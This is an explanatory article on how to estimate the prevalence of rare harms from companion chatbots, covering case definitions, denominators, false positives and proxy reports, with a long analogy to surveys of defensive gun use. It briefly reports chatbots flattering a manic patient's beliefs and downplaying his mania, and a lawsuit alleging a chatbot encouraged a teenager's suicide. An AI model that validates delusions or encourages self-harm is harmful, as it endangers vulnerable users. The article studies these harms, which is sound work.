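# Estimating How Common Rare Chatbot Harms Are from Second-Hand and Proxy Reports

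## What is being counted, and why low rates are hard to measure

Companion AI is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. It includes products built for the purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT when used this way. Clinicians, families and journalists have described people who came to serious harm while using these systems, and researchers have begun trying to estimate how many there are. There is no settled figure, because the harms are uncommon, people are ashamed of some of them, and a person with a delusion usually does not recognise it as one.

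*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 articles on the subject. Four of the harms in that literature matter most here: AI-associated psychosis, suicidal crisis, emotional dependence on a chatbot, and withdrawal from other people. AI-associated psychosis means delusions or other psychotic symptoms linked with chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them. Suicidal crisis has led to several lawsuits. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes one in which the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son to take his own life. Research effort does not match severity, as Diel and colleagues found 36 articles on dependence and only seven on psychosis.

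A single case can be hard to classify. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient for whom both a full clinical history and the chat transcript were available, which is rare. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT about what he believed was a spiritual awakening. The replies flattered his insight and played down the possibility that he was manic. He refused the antipsychotic that hospital doctors prescribed, citing the chatbot's advice. They detained him under mental health law and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, and he recovered over the following weeks. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual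 psychosis". Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the likelier cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

### Case definition, period and denominator

Whether he belongs in a count depends on the case definition, the rule for what counts as one instance of the harm. In *Lesson 1* of its epidemiology course, the CDC, the US public health agency, chooses the case definition first, then counts the cases, then divides them by the size of the population. Definitions of AI-associated psychosis differ widely. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses a narrow one: persistent false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build together through sustained interaction. The man above plausibly meets it, but someone who has never opened ChatGPT and is convinced it is spying on him does not. A looser definition, such as "psychosis involving AI", would include both.

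Dependence is even harder to count because it has no natural threshold. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 Elon University survey of 1,000 people who use AI for social or emotional purposes. It found that 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, and 11% would rather talk with AI than with friends or family. Any of these could serve as a crude marker of dependence, and the count varies about threefold depending on which is used, even before considering whether the attachment is harmful.

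A rate also needs a time period. Prevalence is the share of people affected during a stated period, and incidence is the rate at which new cases arise. Suppose that in a population of 100,000, twelve people a year develop a psychosis that lasts two months. On any given day, about two people are ill. Over a year, about fourteen are ill at some point, counting the twelve new cases and the two left over from the year before. A headline could therefore report two, twelve or fourteen cases per 100,000 people.

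The last part of a rate is its denominator, the group it is a share of. Some well-known figures have none. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals from 31 countries, by Mills Rodrigo's count, but people choose whether to submit them, so the population they come from is unknown. Other figures are compared despite having different denominators. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and classed 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis. They write that this "converges" with OpenAI's report of possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. But the first figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more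 than three years and the second is a share of chatbot users in a week, so their closeness is not evidence that either is right.

### Three questions that get confused

"How many people have AI psychosis?" can mean how many people with psychosis use chatbots, how many got worse while using them, or how many the chatbots harmed.

Only the last is about cause, which is difficult to establish. In López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, gives three ways in which heavy chatbot use and psychosis could go together. The use could be a symptom, just as one of Sarma's patients takes many showers when becoming manic, though the showers do not cause the mania. It could set off an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it could speed up or worsen an illness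 that was already developing.

Counts from the same set of patients can differ widely depending on what is counted. In the Vanderbilt records, Bergson and colleagues found 73 people with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in some relevant way. Of these, 17 had used a chatbot neutrally, for instance to look up recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of it. Raters judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of the remaining 28.

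In total, 45 patients had documented chatbot use, which is certainly far too low as an answer to the first question. Mills Rodrigo cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used AI chatbots weekly, and psychiatrists have little reason to record everyday uses such as looking up a recipe. The answer to the second question is 28. For the third, the closest match in the records is the three "catalyst" cases, in which new symptoms appeared in previously healthy people. In another 18 "amplifier" cases, the raters thought the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse, and if they were right, those patients were harmed too. But the raters worked from clinicians' notes and could not know how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. The number harmed among the 28 could therefore be anywhere from none to all, depending on what one is willing to infer.

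Confusing the first question with the third makes the count rise with adoption. If a quarter of adults use companion AI and it has no effect on psychosis, about a quarter of the people who become psychotic this year will still be users, and each will have a chat log for relatives to find. A causal estimate has to subtract the people who would have developed psychosis without a chatbot.

A randomised trial does this by design. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned UK adults to chatbots tuned to be warmer and more relationship-seeking or colder and more formal. The warmer chatbots caused a rise in sadness at the end of conversations of about 6 points on a 100-point scale, which is a mild and common outcome. With 3,534 participants across two trials, the same design could not detect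 an effect on an outcome that affects one person in several thousand, and no ethics committee would let a trial continue until enough people had been harmed to detect it.

### How many people use companion AI

Most estimates of harm are expressed as a share of users, so the number of users matters as much as the number of cases. The Elon survey's headline finding is that 27% of internet-using US adults are "AI companion users". This group includes anyone who used AI chatbots at least occasionally and had used one in the past six months for any of seven purposes: amusement, sharing experiences, personal advice, company when lonely, discussing feelings, roleplay or romantic chat.

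Much of the use on that list is entertainment. Rainie and Husser (2026) report, in the tables to *The Rise of AI Companions*, that 66% of the qualifying group had used AI for entertainment, 38% for personal advice, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. The group makes up 27% of internet-using adults, so the last two figures come to roughly 5% and 2.4% of all internet-using adults. Answers also varied with the wording of the question. When asked outright whether they considered AI a friend, 31% of the group said yes, but 17% of the same people chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when the other options were "just a tool" and mostly a tool with some friendly conversation.

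The British figures come from a questionnaire that the 2,028 adults in one of Kirk and colleagues' trials answered before it began. Over the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, conversation or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of that 33% used general-purpose AI, and few used a product designed for companionship. The sample matched the census on demographics, but participants were willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month, so they may have been keener on AI than other British adults.

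The table takes a hypothetical harm that affects 10 in every 100,000 people in each survey's population and divides the number affected by the size of each group. It assumes that all ten people belong to every group, which may overstate the rate in the narrower ones.

| Group | Share of the survey's population | Cases per 10,000 in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1 |
| UK, any companion use in the past year | 33% | 3 |
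| UK, weekly | 8% | 12.5 |
| UK, daily | 4% | 25 |
| US, any of Elon's seven purposes | 27% | about 4 |
| US, when lonely | about 5% | about 19 |
| US, romantic chat | about 2.4% | about 40 |

The same ten people yield a rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 250, depending on the denominator. Survey results also differ even when the surveys seem to measure the same thing. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that one in seven respondents chatted with an AI romantic companion, based on an online survey of 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30 in committed relationships. The comparable share of young adults in Elon's data, which include single people, is closer to one in 25.

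### Why ordinary surveys find almost nothing

Suppose the true rate of some harm is 1 in 10,000 adults and a pollster interviews 4,000, about as many as YouGov screened for Elon. The expected number of cases is 0.4, and the pollster will find none two times in three. If the pollster finds one, the estimate is 1 in 4,000, which is two and a half times too high. Zero cases in 4,000 is statistically compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 1,300, so finding none doesn't show that the harm is negligible. The pollster would need a million interviews to expect 100 cases, which is enough for a standard error of about a tenth of the estimate.

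Interviewing only companion users does not fix the design. Cases are about four times as common among Elon's 27%, but finding 1,000 such people took 4,000 screening interviews, and the expected number of cases among them is again about 0.4.

Individual clinicians also see too few patients to measure such low rates. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after the press reports, but it never came. The Vanderbilt figure works out to one documented case per 7,700 mental health patients, so a psychiatrist who saw a thousand patients over those years would most likely have seen no cases. The absence of a wave is decent evidence that the harm isn't common, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 50,000.

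### False positives and the Rogan-Gladen correction

When rates are low, mistakes in identifying cases are a larger problem than having too few cases, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce those mistakes. It only provides more cases.

Three quantities describe how well a survey question, or a program that flags conversations, identifies cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves out. Precision is the share of reported or flagged cases that are true. Sensitivity and specificity are properties of the question or program, at least within one population, but precision also depends on how common the harm is and falls sharply when the harm is rare.

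In a group of 100,000 people with a true rate of 0.1%, 100 are cases. Suppose a survey question has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, which would be excellent for a single item about delusions. It detects 80 of the 100 cases and wrongly counts 1% of the other 99,900 people, or 999. The survey therefore records 1,079 cases, an observed rate of 1.08%, which is nearly eleven times the true rate. Only 80 of the 1,079 are real cases, a precision of about 7%.

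If sensitivity and specificity are known, the error can be undone. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the derivation. The observed rate has two parts, the true cases detected and the non-cases wrongly included:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

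Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079 / 0.79 = 0.1%, the correct rate.

Small errors in specificity can greatly change the corrected rate because its numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. If a researcher assumes that specificity is 98.9% when it is really 99%, the corrected rate comes out at about −0.03%, which is impossible. Assuming 99.1% gives 0.23%, more than double the true rate. An error of the same size in sensitivity would barely change the result.

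Edwards and colleagues point out that a negative result means no true rate could have produced the observed rate with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. In a finite sample, chance can also produce a negative result. An observed rate of 1.08% rules out any specificity below 98.92%, because a less specific question would have produced more false positives than there were positives altogether. The real specificity could be anywhere from 98.92% to 100%.

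Measuring specificity requires a validation study, in which clinicians examine a sample of people and compare their findings with the survey answers. Edwards and colleagues describe an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive. The validation data for the rapid test included 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive, so the estimated specificity was 96.9%. Correcting for test error lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. In the chatbot example, keeping the error from estimating specificity to a fifth of the true rate would require a validation sample of roughly 400,000 people known not to be cases. The question must also be about as accurate in the survey population as it was in the validation study. One that works well for psychiatric inpatients may produce false positives among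 teenagers who use "delusional" as slang.

An item in the Elon survey shows the risk. Fifteen per cent of its companion users, or about 4% of internet-using adults, said that their bot at times makes them feel less in touch with reality. Elon did not offer this as a measure of psychosis. If someone used it as one, at most one yes in forty would be a true case, even if as many as 1 in 1,000 internet-using adults had AI-associated psychosis and all of them said yes.

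### The indirect sources

A direct survey of a few thousand people therefore finds few true cases and many false ones, and it also misses what respondents hide or fail to notice. Each indirect source measures something different. In proxy reports, relatives and friends describe one identified person, based on the behaviour they happened to see. In network scale-up, respondents say how many affected people they know, so each interview covers hundreds of people, but the method depends on respondents knowing about their acquaintances' trouble. List experiments ask respondents only how many items on a list apply to them, which gives a group rate without revealing any individual's answer. Platform telemetry, the figures that companies derive from their own chat logs and accounts, covers enormous numbers of conversations and records what users typed, but nobody examines the users themselves. Clinical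 records cover only people who reached care and whose clinician recorded the chatbot use. Support groups and incident databases hold only the accounts that someone chose to submit.

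## Asking people about themselves

The most direct way to estimate a harm's prevalence is to ask a sample of people whether it has happened to them. Researchers know how many people they asked, so they can calculate a rate, and some harms, such as feeling unable to stop talking to a bot, are hard for anyone else to see. Researchers therefore treat self-report as the benchmark for indirect methods. They usually consider a list experiment successful if it yields a higher rate of something shameful than a direct question does, and they compare a parent's account of a child with the child's own.

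The benchmark is also unreliable, and can be too low or too high. Someone ashamed of a romance with a chatbot may deny it, someone convinced that ChatGPT has revealed a cosmic mission will say no when asked about delusions, and people in the middle of a crisis mostly don't fill in questionnaires. Other respondents click without reading, claim something outrageous for fun, or invent whatever will qualify them for the payment. Criminologists have argued for thirty years about which kind of error is larger when the event is rare, using the question of how often Americans defend themselves with guns as their test case.

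### The dispute over defensive gun use

Kleck and Gertz (1995), in *Armed Resistance to Crime*, surveyed 4,977 US adults anonymously by telephone. Interviewers asked whether the respondent or anyone else in the household had used a gun for protection in the past five years, "even if it was not fired", and whether this had happened in the past twelve months. They then asked people who said yes a long series of questions about the incident. An incident counted as genuine only if it involved contact with another person, a specific crime that the respondent thought was under way, and at least a verbal threat to use the gun. Supervisors called back everyone who reported a use. About 1.33% of adults said they had used a gun defensively in the past year, which scales up to roughly 2.5 million uses.

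The National Crime Victimization Survey, which the Census Bureau runs for the Justice Department, gave a figure of about 116,000 for 1993–94. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) reported that the two surveys' estimates differ by a factor of nearly 22. The surveys themselves differ in almost every respect. Census interviewers speak to about 100,000 people in 50,000 households, but ask about self-defence only if the person first reports being the victim of a crime. Even then, they ask what the victim did for protection and don't ask specifically about guns. Kleck and Gertz argued that many victims would not mention having used one. The interviewers are federal employees who know the respondent's name and address, and 88% of the violent crimes in the survey happened away from the victim's home, where having the gun was often illegal.

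David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, replied in 1997 that the larger figure could consist almost entirely of mistakes. In a sample of about 5,000, 1.33% is 66 people. If only two of them had really used a gun, the other 64 would be false positives, but they would make up just 1.3% of the people who hadn't used one, an error rate most survey researchers would accept. Errors in the other direction can't compensate, because only people who really used a gun can wrongly deny it. *Defensive Gun Uses*, a paper on a later national survey, points out that a few false reports can produce a large overestimate even if every true user conceals the incident. *It’s JAMA time, baby! Junk science presented as public health research* (2025) applies the same argument to another rare event, in a survey that asked people whether they had ever been at the scene of a mass shooting.

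Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, accepted Hemenway's arithmetic showing that false positives could outnumber true ones, but rejected his inference because he had assumed a tiny true rate. They thought false positives unlikely in their survey because someone inventing an incident had to improvise up to 19 consistent answers, while someone hiding one only had to say no. The stories were also less dramatic than one would expect from boasters, with only 8% claiming to have wounded anyone and 3% describing a shootout. Almost all the interviewers recalled asking the key question and hearing a long silence or a suspicious "Who wants to know?", followed by a no. Only one thought that a respondent had made up an incident.

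Kleck and Gertz concluded that surveys of illegal behaviour probably have a sensitivity below 50% and a specificity close to 100%. Their main evidence came from studies that compared what people said about their drug use with chemical tests. Among 114 arrestees, 85 tested positive for cocaine, and 61 of those 85 had denied using it. Nobody who tested negative had claimed to use it.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second is much weaker, because only 29 of the arrestees tested negative and could therefore have given a false positive. Zero out of 29 is statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 10%, and the dispute depends on differences of a single percentage point. Under the Rogan-Gladen correction, with an observed rate of 1.33% and a sensitivity of 50%, a specificity of 99.7% implies that 2.1% of adults used a gun defensively, or about four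 million people. A specificity of 98.7% implies 0.06%, or about 120,000, which is close to the crime survey's figure. The drug studies are not precise enough to show which specificity is closer to the truth. False positives may also be more common for defensive gun use, since some people may be proud of having driven off a burglar, while arrestees have little reason to boast of cocaine use.

Hemenway also compared Kleck and Gertz's survey with outside figures. The survey implied more defensive gun uses in burglaries than the crime survey's estimate of all burglaries of occupied homes, and more gunshot wounds than emergency rooms could account for. Kleck and Gertz answered that the crime survey misses many crimes, that wounded burglars avoid hospitals, and that only about 40 of their cases involved burglary, too few for a reliable subtotal. These points about the details are fair, but they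 also make the estimate hard to refute with any existing record. Kleck and Gertz had already expressed some doubt about the woundings in 1995, when they noted that their respondents' claims implied hitting an adversary in 53% of the incidents in which they fired, compared with 37% for police officers. They suspected that some people "remembered with favor" their marksmanship.

Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig describe a second survey, modelled on the first, in the National Institute of Justice's *Guns in America* (1997). Forty-five respondents reported using a gun against someone in the past year, including a woman who reported 52 occasions. Taken literally, the answers implied 23 million uses a year. When Cook and Ludwig applied criteria like Kleck and Gertz's to each respondent's most recent incident, only 19 of the 45 remained, representing 1.5 million people. That is statistically consistent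 with the earlier estimate, and Kleck and Gertz counted the survey as confirmation. Cook and Ludwig drew the opposite conclusion, because the answers implied that the number of women who had used guns against rapists exceeded the crime survey's total number of rapes. A survey that asks nearly the same questions will reproduce the same errors, so the agreement shows mainly that sampling error isn't the problem.

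The most useful evidence is an experiment, described by the National Research Council, in which David McDowall and colleagues asked the same 3,006 people both sets of questions in random order. The crime survey's questions produced a third as many reports as the other set. If that ratio held nationally, the wording and the restriction to crime victims would explain about a factor of three and leave a factor of seven unexplained. However, the sample over-represented gun owners, and people can misreport in answer to either set of questions. The council knew of no factual basis for determining the direction of the reporting errors.

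The gap is no smaller today. Anestis, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use*, cite an analysis of 35 years of the crime survey that estimates 61,000 to 65,000 defensive gun uses a year. They also surveyed 3,000 randomly sampled adults with access to a gun, and they call past-year use rare. Yet about 20 respondents said they had shown a gun to someone threatening them in the past year, which would scale up to around 650,000 people, ten times the crime survey's figure. *A New Armed Citizen Survey That is Endlessly Fascinating*, an article in the National Rifle Association's magazine American Rifleman, reports a 2026 estimate of 2.2 million.

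Surveys don't always exaggerate rare events. *Gun theft from private citizens in the US 2020–2024* (Hemenway, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that 47 of 4,043 gun owners reported a theft in the past five years, or about 200,000 owners a year nationally. Police forces record about 168,000 such reports a year and the crime survey finds somewhat under 150,000 thefts, so the three sources roughly agree. Theft is concrete, and people gain little by inventing one. The survey also asked only gun owners, which left fewer people who could answer yes by mistake. A survey about chatbot harm could likewise question only heavy users. It would have more trouble finding a question as concrete and as unlikely to attract invented reports, since "the chatbot made me lose touch with reality" is much vaguer than "someone stole my gun".

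### Telescoping

People often remember an event as more recent than it was, an error survey researchers call telescoping. A person who confronted a burglar eighteen months ago may sincerely place the incident in the past year. That person can still answer detailed follow-up questions consistently, so asking them does not prevent this error.

The Census Bureau measured telescoping by interviewing victims of crimes already in police files. Kleck and Gertz report that when asked about the past 12 months, victims included 21% of the crimes from 13 or 14 months earlier. They calculated that if people misdated events from the whole preceding year at that rate, their estimate would fall from 2.5 million to about 2.1 million. They thought forgetting would more than offset this, and cited as evidence that their one-year question gave a higher annual rate than their five-year question. But telescoping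 would produce the same pattern, because older incidents misdated into the one-year window inflate a small total, while many of the incidents misdated within the five-year window were already in the count.

The crime survey's remedy is the bounding interview. Census interviewers return to the same household every six months, and each interview marks the start of the next recall period. If a respondent in July describes a burglary that already appears in the notes from January, the interviewer can remove the duplicate. A first interview has no earlier notes to check against, and neither does a one-off survey like Kleck and Gertz's. For most of the crime survey's history, the Bureau left crimes reported in first interviews out of its published estimates.

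Telescoping can explain at most a modest part of a twenty-fold gap. It may matter even less for companion AI, because the harm is new. If twice as many people had a chatbot-related crisis this year as last year, and respondents misdated 21% of last year's cases to this year, this year's count would be inflated by only about 10%. The bias will grow as past cases accumulate. Repeated interviews would control it and also show whether a crisis began before or after heavy chatbot use.

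### Careless, joking and automated respondents

Kleck and Gertz's interviewers at least called people at random. Many surveys about AI rely on opt-in online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires for money, and the false-positive rate in these panels can be far higher than 1%.

For *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), the Pew Research Center asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic, though the true share is practically zero. Some of these people presumably tick yes to everything because they expect it to qualify them for more paid surveys, and some may also have lied about their age or ethnicity. Such answers had already produced alarming headlines. After a December 2023 opt-in poll found that a fifth of young Americans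 considered the Holocaust a myth, Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%.

In May 2020 the CDC surveyed 502 adults online, and 4% said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to protect themselves against COVID-19. Litman and colleagues repeated the survey in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (2023), adding questions to catch careless respondents. Between 80% and 90% of the reports of swallowing cleaning products came from people who failed those checks, and they attributed the rest to respondents misreading the question. Some people may still have drunk bleach, since poison centres did see real exposures to cleaning products during the pandemic, but the survey could not have detected them among the much larger number of false reports.

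Software can now pass the attention checks used in online surveys. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that fills in surveys while keeping up a consistent persona. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reported that it passed 99.8% of attention checks. This result doesn't measure how many respondents in ordinary panels are programs. It is easier to document people using AI for help with some of their answers. When Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked members of the online panel Prolific for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), about a third admitted having used AI to help answer open-ended questions. This is a particular problem for research on companion AI, because the heaviest chatbot users may also be the most likely to let a chatbot answer for them. A program told to play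 a lonely 22-year-old could also give a plausible account of emotional dependence.

### Delusion-like experiences with AI

The most detailed self-report study of AI and psychotic symptoms so far is *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026), which surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific in July 2025. The study excluded 44 people who failed an attention check and seven who skipped too many questions. Of the remaining 952, 846 had used generative AI.

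Buck and Maheux divided these users with the brief Prodromal Questionnaire, a list of 21 unusual experiences that can precede psychosis. Respondents mark the ones they have had and rate how distressing each one was. The 241 users with a distress score of 20 or more formed the "elevated risk" group, and the other 605 counted as low risk. The cutoff is only for screening, and it would take a clinician's interview to establish that someone was at high risk.

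The elevated-risk users were more than twice as likely to use chatbots several times a day (22% against 10%), and about half regarded an AI system as a friend, compared with 29% of the low-risk group. All users then rated 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI, and Buck and Maheux counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as endorsements. In the elevated-risk group, between 13.3% and 30.7% endorsed each statement. The range in the low-risk group was 2.8% to 14.7%. A few of the statements show how much they vary:

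| Statement | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |
| AI systems use their users' data to influence world events | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| AI interacts with me in a special way because of who I am | 25.7% | 7.6% |
| AI helps me make sense of secret messages intended only for me | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |
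| Others are using AI to harm me | 13.7% | 2.8% |

The most endorsed statement is a political opinion that many sane people hold. The second is arguably true, and so is the third for anyone whose chatbot remembers earlier conversations. The statement about secret messages is much harder to interpret innocently, but agreeing with it still doesn't show how firmly the person believes it, how long they have believed it, or whether the belief has caused any trouble. None of the 16 statements comes close to a case definition for AI-associated psychosis.

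Survey statements that describe the content of a belief without labelling it a delusion have higher sensitivity, because people who lack insight will deny having a delusion but may readily agree that AI has shown them hidden truths. They also have lower specificity, because the same words fit opinions, jokes and ordinary product features.

Careless answers could account for endorsement rates above 2.8%, the lowest figure in the low-risk group, because careless respondents would not be spread evenly between the groups. Someone who agreed with everything would also report many unusual and distressing experiences on the Prodromal Questionnaire, which would put them in the elevated-risk group. Someone clicking at random would probably end up there too, having marked about half of the 21 experiences and given them middling distress ratings.

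Suppose that 32 of the 846 users (3.8%) agreed with every statement. All 32 would be in the elevated-risk group and make up 13.3% of it, the same percentage that endorsed the least endorsed statement. These users alone could therefore account for the lowest figure in the published range, even if none of their reports were genuine. It would take about 80 users answering at random to have the same effect, because only two of the five possible answers count as endorsement.

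For the more widely endorsed statements, the difference between the groups would shrink but remain. Without the 32 hypothetical yes-sayers, 26 of the remaining 209 elevated-risk users, or 12%, would endorse the statement about secret messages, which is still nearly twice the low-risk figure. The difference is therefore probably real, though perhaps much smaller than it appears. Some of it may also arise because both questionnaires ask about similar experiences, an overlap that Buck and Maheux acknowledge.

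Nobody knows how many respondents simply agreed with everything. Pew's 12% is probably too high an estimate, because Prolific verifies its members' identities, and the attention checks presumably removed the most careless respondents. The scale's high internal consistency doesn't settle the question. Agreeing with any of the 16 statements raises the score, so a single underlying tendency towards delusions and a habit of agreeing with everything would both produce consistent answers. Reversing the wording of half the statements would have helped to separate the two. The study supports the claim that young people with psychosis-like symptoms report more of these interactions with AI. Buck and Maheux don't offer a rate for young Americans in general, since their sample was whoever responded to a listing that paid $4.

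### Checks a survey can include

Questions that nobody could truthfully answer yes to are the easiest check for false reports. A survey of companion AI could ask about an app that does not exist, or include a claim as implausible as Pew's submarine licence. The share who say yes roughly indicates how many false yeses to expect on the real questions. If 2% claim to use the fictitious app and 2.5% report a chatbot-induced breakdown, false reports may account for most of the breakdowns. The check misses honest respondents who misunderstood the real question. In research on psychosis, dropping everyone who fails the check could also remove some true cases, because a person with grandiose delusions might sincerely claim to command a submarine. It is safer to report results both with and without these respondents.

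Asking people who say yes to describe what happened does more to establish what their answer means. Cook and Ludwig's cases fell from 45 to 19 once they examined the details. For the Elon survey's item about feeling less in touch with reality, asking what happened, how long it lasted and whether anyone else noticed would separate a late night of roleplay from something a psychiatrist would worry about. People can now have AI write such descriptions, so a live conversation is more reliable than a text box. Checking the yes answers alone can only lower the estimate, so researchers also need to check some of the people who said no. Kleck and Gertz's supervisors called back a random fifth of the people who had reported no gun use. For a harm affecting one person in thousands, even that would find very few hidden cases, and researchers would do better to concentrate on people who said no but show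 other signs of trouble, such as very heavy chatbot use or a recent hospital stay.

A repeat interview tests whether the answer is stable. Suppose a question wrongly picks up 1% of non-cases and their mistakes are random. Among 100,000 non-cases, 1,000 will say yes in any one interview, but only about ten will say yes in both. Requiring two yeses also misses more true cases. If a true case says yes 80% of the time, only 64% will say yes both times. That loss is worth accepting when the harm is rare. But repeating the interview removes only errors that vary between interviews, and someone who misread the question in March may well misread it again in June. It also won't catch an AI program that poses as a respondent and keeps notes on its persona, because the program will give the same answer every time.

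## Asking one person about another they know well

A second-hand report is an account of harm from someone other than the person harmed. If it is about an identified person, it is also a proxy report. For example, a wife may report a delusion that her husband would deny. Surveys use proxies to ask about people who are too young, too ill or too hard to reach to answer for themselves.

The researcher first needs a rule for matching informants with subjects, because informants who can choose whom to describe will tend to choose the most dramatic case they know. Informants then report what they have seen or heard, such as nights spent at a screen, a resignation or strange remarks over dinner. The researcher infers something about the subject's condition from these reports. Since each informant answers for one subject, the denominator is the number of subjects.

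Researchers measure how accurate informants are by asking the subjects the same question and treating the subjects' answers as the truth. Sensitivity is the share of the subjects' yes answers that the informants match, and specificity is the share of their no answers that the informants match. This works well for theft, since people generally know whether their phone is missing, but it can fail completely for delusions. If a man denies having a delusion that his wife correctly reports, the usual scoring counts her answer as a false positive.

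### Parents and teenagers' chatbot use

In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 pairs of US parents and teenagers about chatbots. The parents belonged to a randomly recruited online panel, and those with more than one child aged 13 to 17 answered about one whom Pew selected at random (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Asked whether, as far as they knew, their teen ever used AI chatbots, 51% of parents said yes, 18% said no and 28% were not sure. Another 4% had never heard of chatbots. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots.

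The size of the error depends on how one counts the unsure parents. Counting them as no gives 51%, 13 points below the teenagers' figure. Leaving them out, along with the parents who had not heard of chatbots, gives 51 out of 69, or 74%, ten points above it. Even if every parent who said yes was right, parents identified at most 80% of the teenage users (51 of every 64).

This gap concerns ordinary use, which is much easier to see than harm. A teenager might well ask a chatbot about homework at the kitchen table. Use for emotional support or advice, which 12% of the teenagers reported, is more private. Teenagers also have a reason to keep quiet about it, since only 18% of parents said they would be comfortable with it. Pew did not ask parents whether their teenagers were using chatbots this way. Even a parent who knew would still have to notice that the use was doing harm.

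### Proxy interviews in the crime survey

The National Crime Victimization Survey has used proxies on a large scale. According to the National Academies' *Procedures and Operations of the National Crime Victimization Survey*, interviewers may accept a proxy when the household's main respondent refuses to let them question a 12- or 13-year-old, when someone is temporarily away, or when someone is physically or mentally unable to answer. The main respondent is supposed to be the most knowledgeable adult in the home. For a person who is unable to answer, the proxy can also be someone from outside the household, such as a professional carer.

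In a memo for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, Brotsos (2020) noted that proxies gave 39% of the interviews about 12- and 13-year-olds between 2009 and 2018, compared with 6% of interviews overall. These proxies reported significantly less crime than children of that age who answered for themselves. The parents may not have known about some of the crimes. But parents who keep interviewers away from their children may also protect them from crime, so that the children really were victims less often.

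Telling these explanations apart requires both answers about the same child. The agency's contractors collected them from 91 parent-child pairs in late 2020, and presented the results in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Update on the NCVS Instrument Redesign* (2022). Two interviewers questioned the parent and the child at the same time on separate video calls, so that neither could hear the other's answers. For theft, the Bureau of Justice Statistics gave these counts:

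| | Parent said yes | Parent said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child said yes | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Child said no | 15 | 38 | 53 |
| Total | 39 | 52 | 91 |

Among the children, 42% said they had been victims of theft, and parents reported theft for 43%. These totals are close because the parents' errors nearly cancelled out. Parents missed 14 of the 38 children who reported a theft (a sensitivity of 63%) and reported thefts for 15 of the 53 children who said there had been none (a specificity of 72%). Christopher Krebs, who presented the comparison, called proxy reporting of theft "perfectly accurate", but that is true only of the totals.

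The parents' errors cancel out only because theft was so common in this group. If parents made errors at the same rates about a harm that affected 1% of children, they would report it for 29%. Parents would probably make fewer false reports in an ordinary survey, because the contractors had recruited many of these families using a form on which the parent said the child had been a victim. Krebs acknowledged that some parents may have felt they were expected to report a crime.

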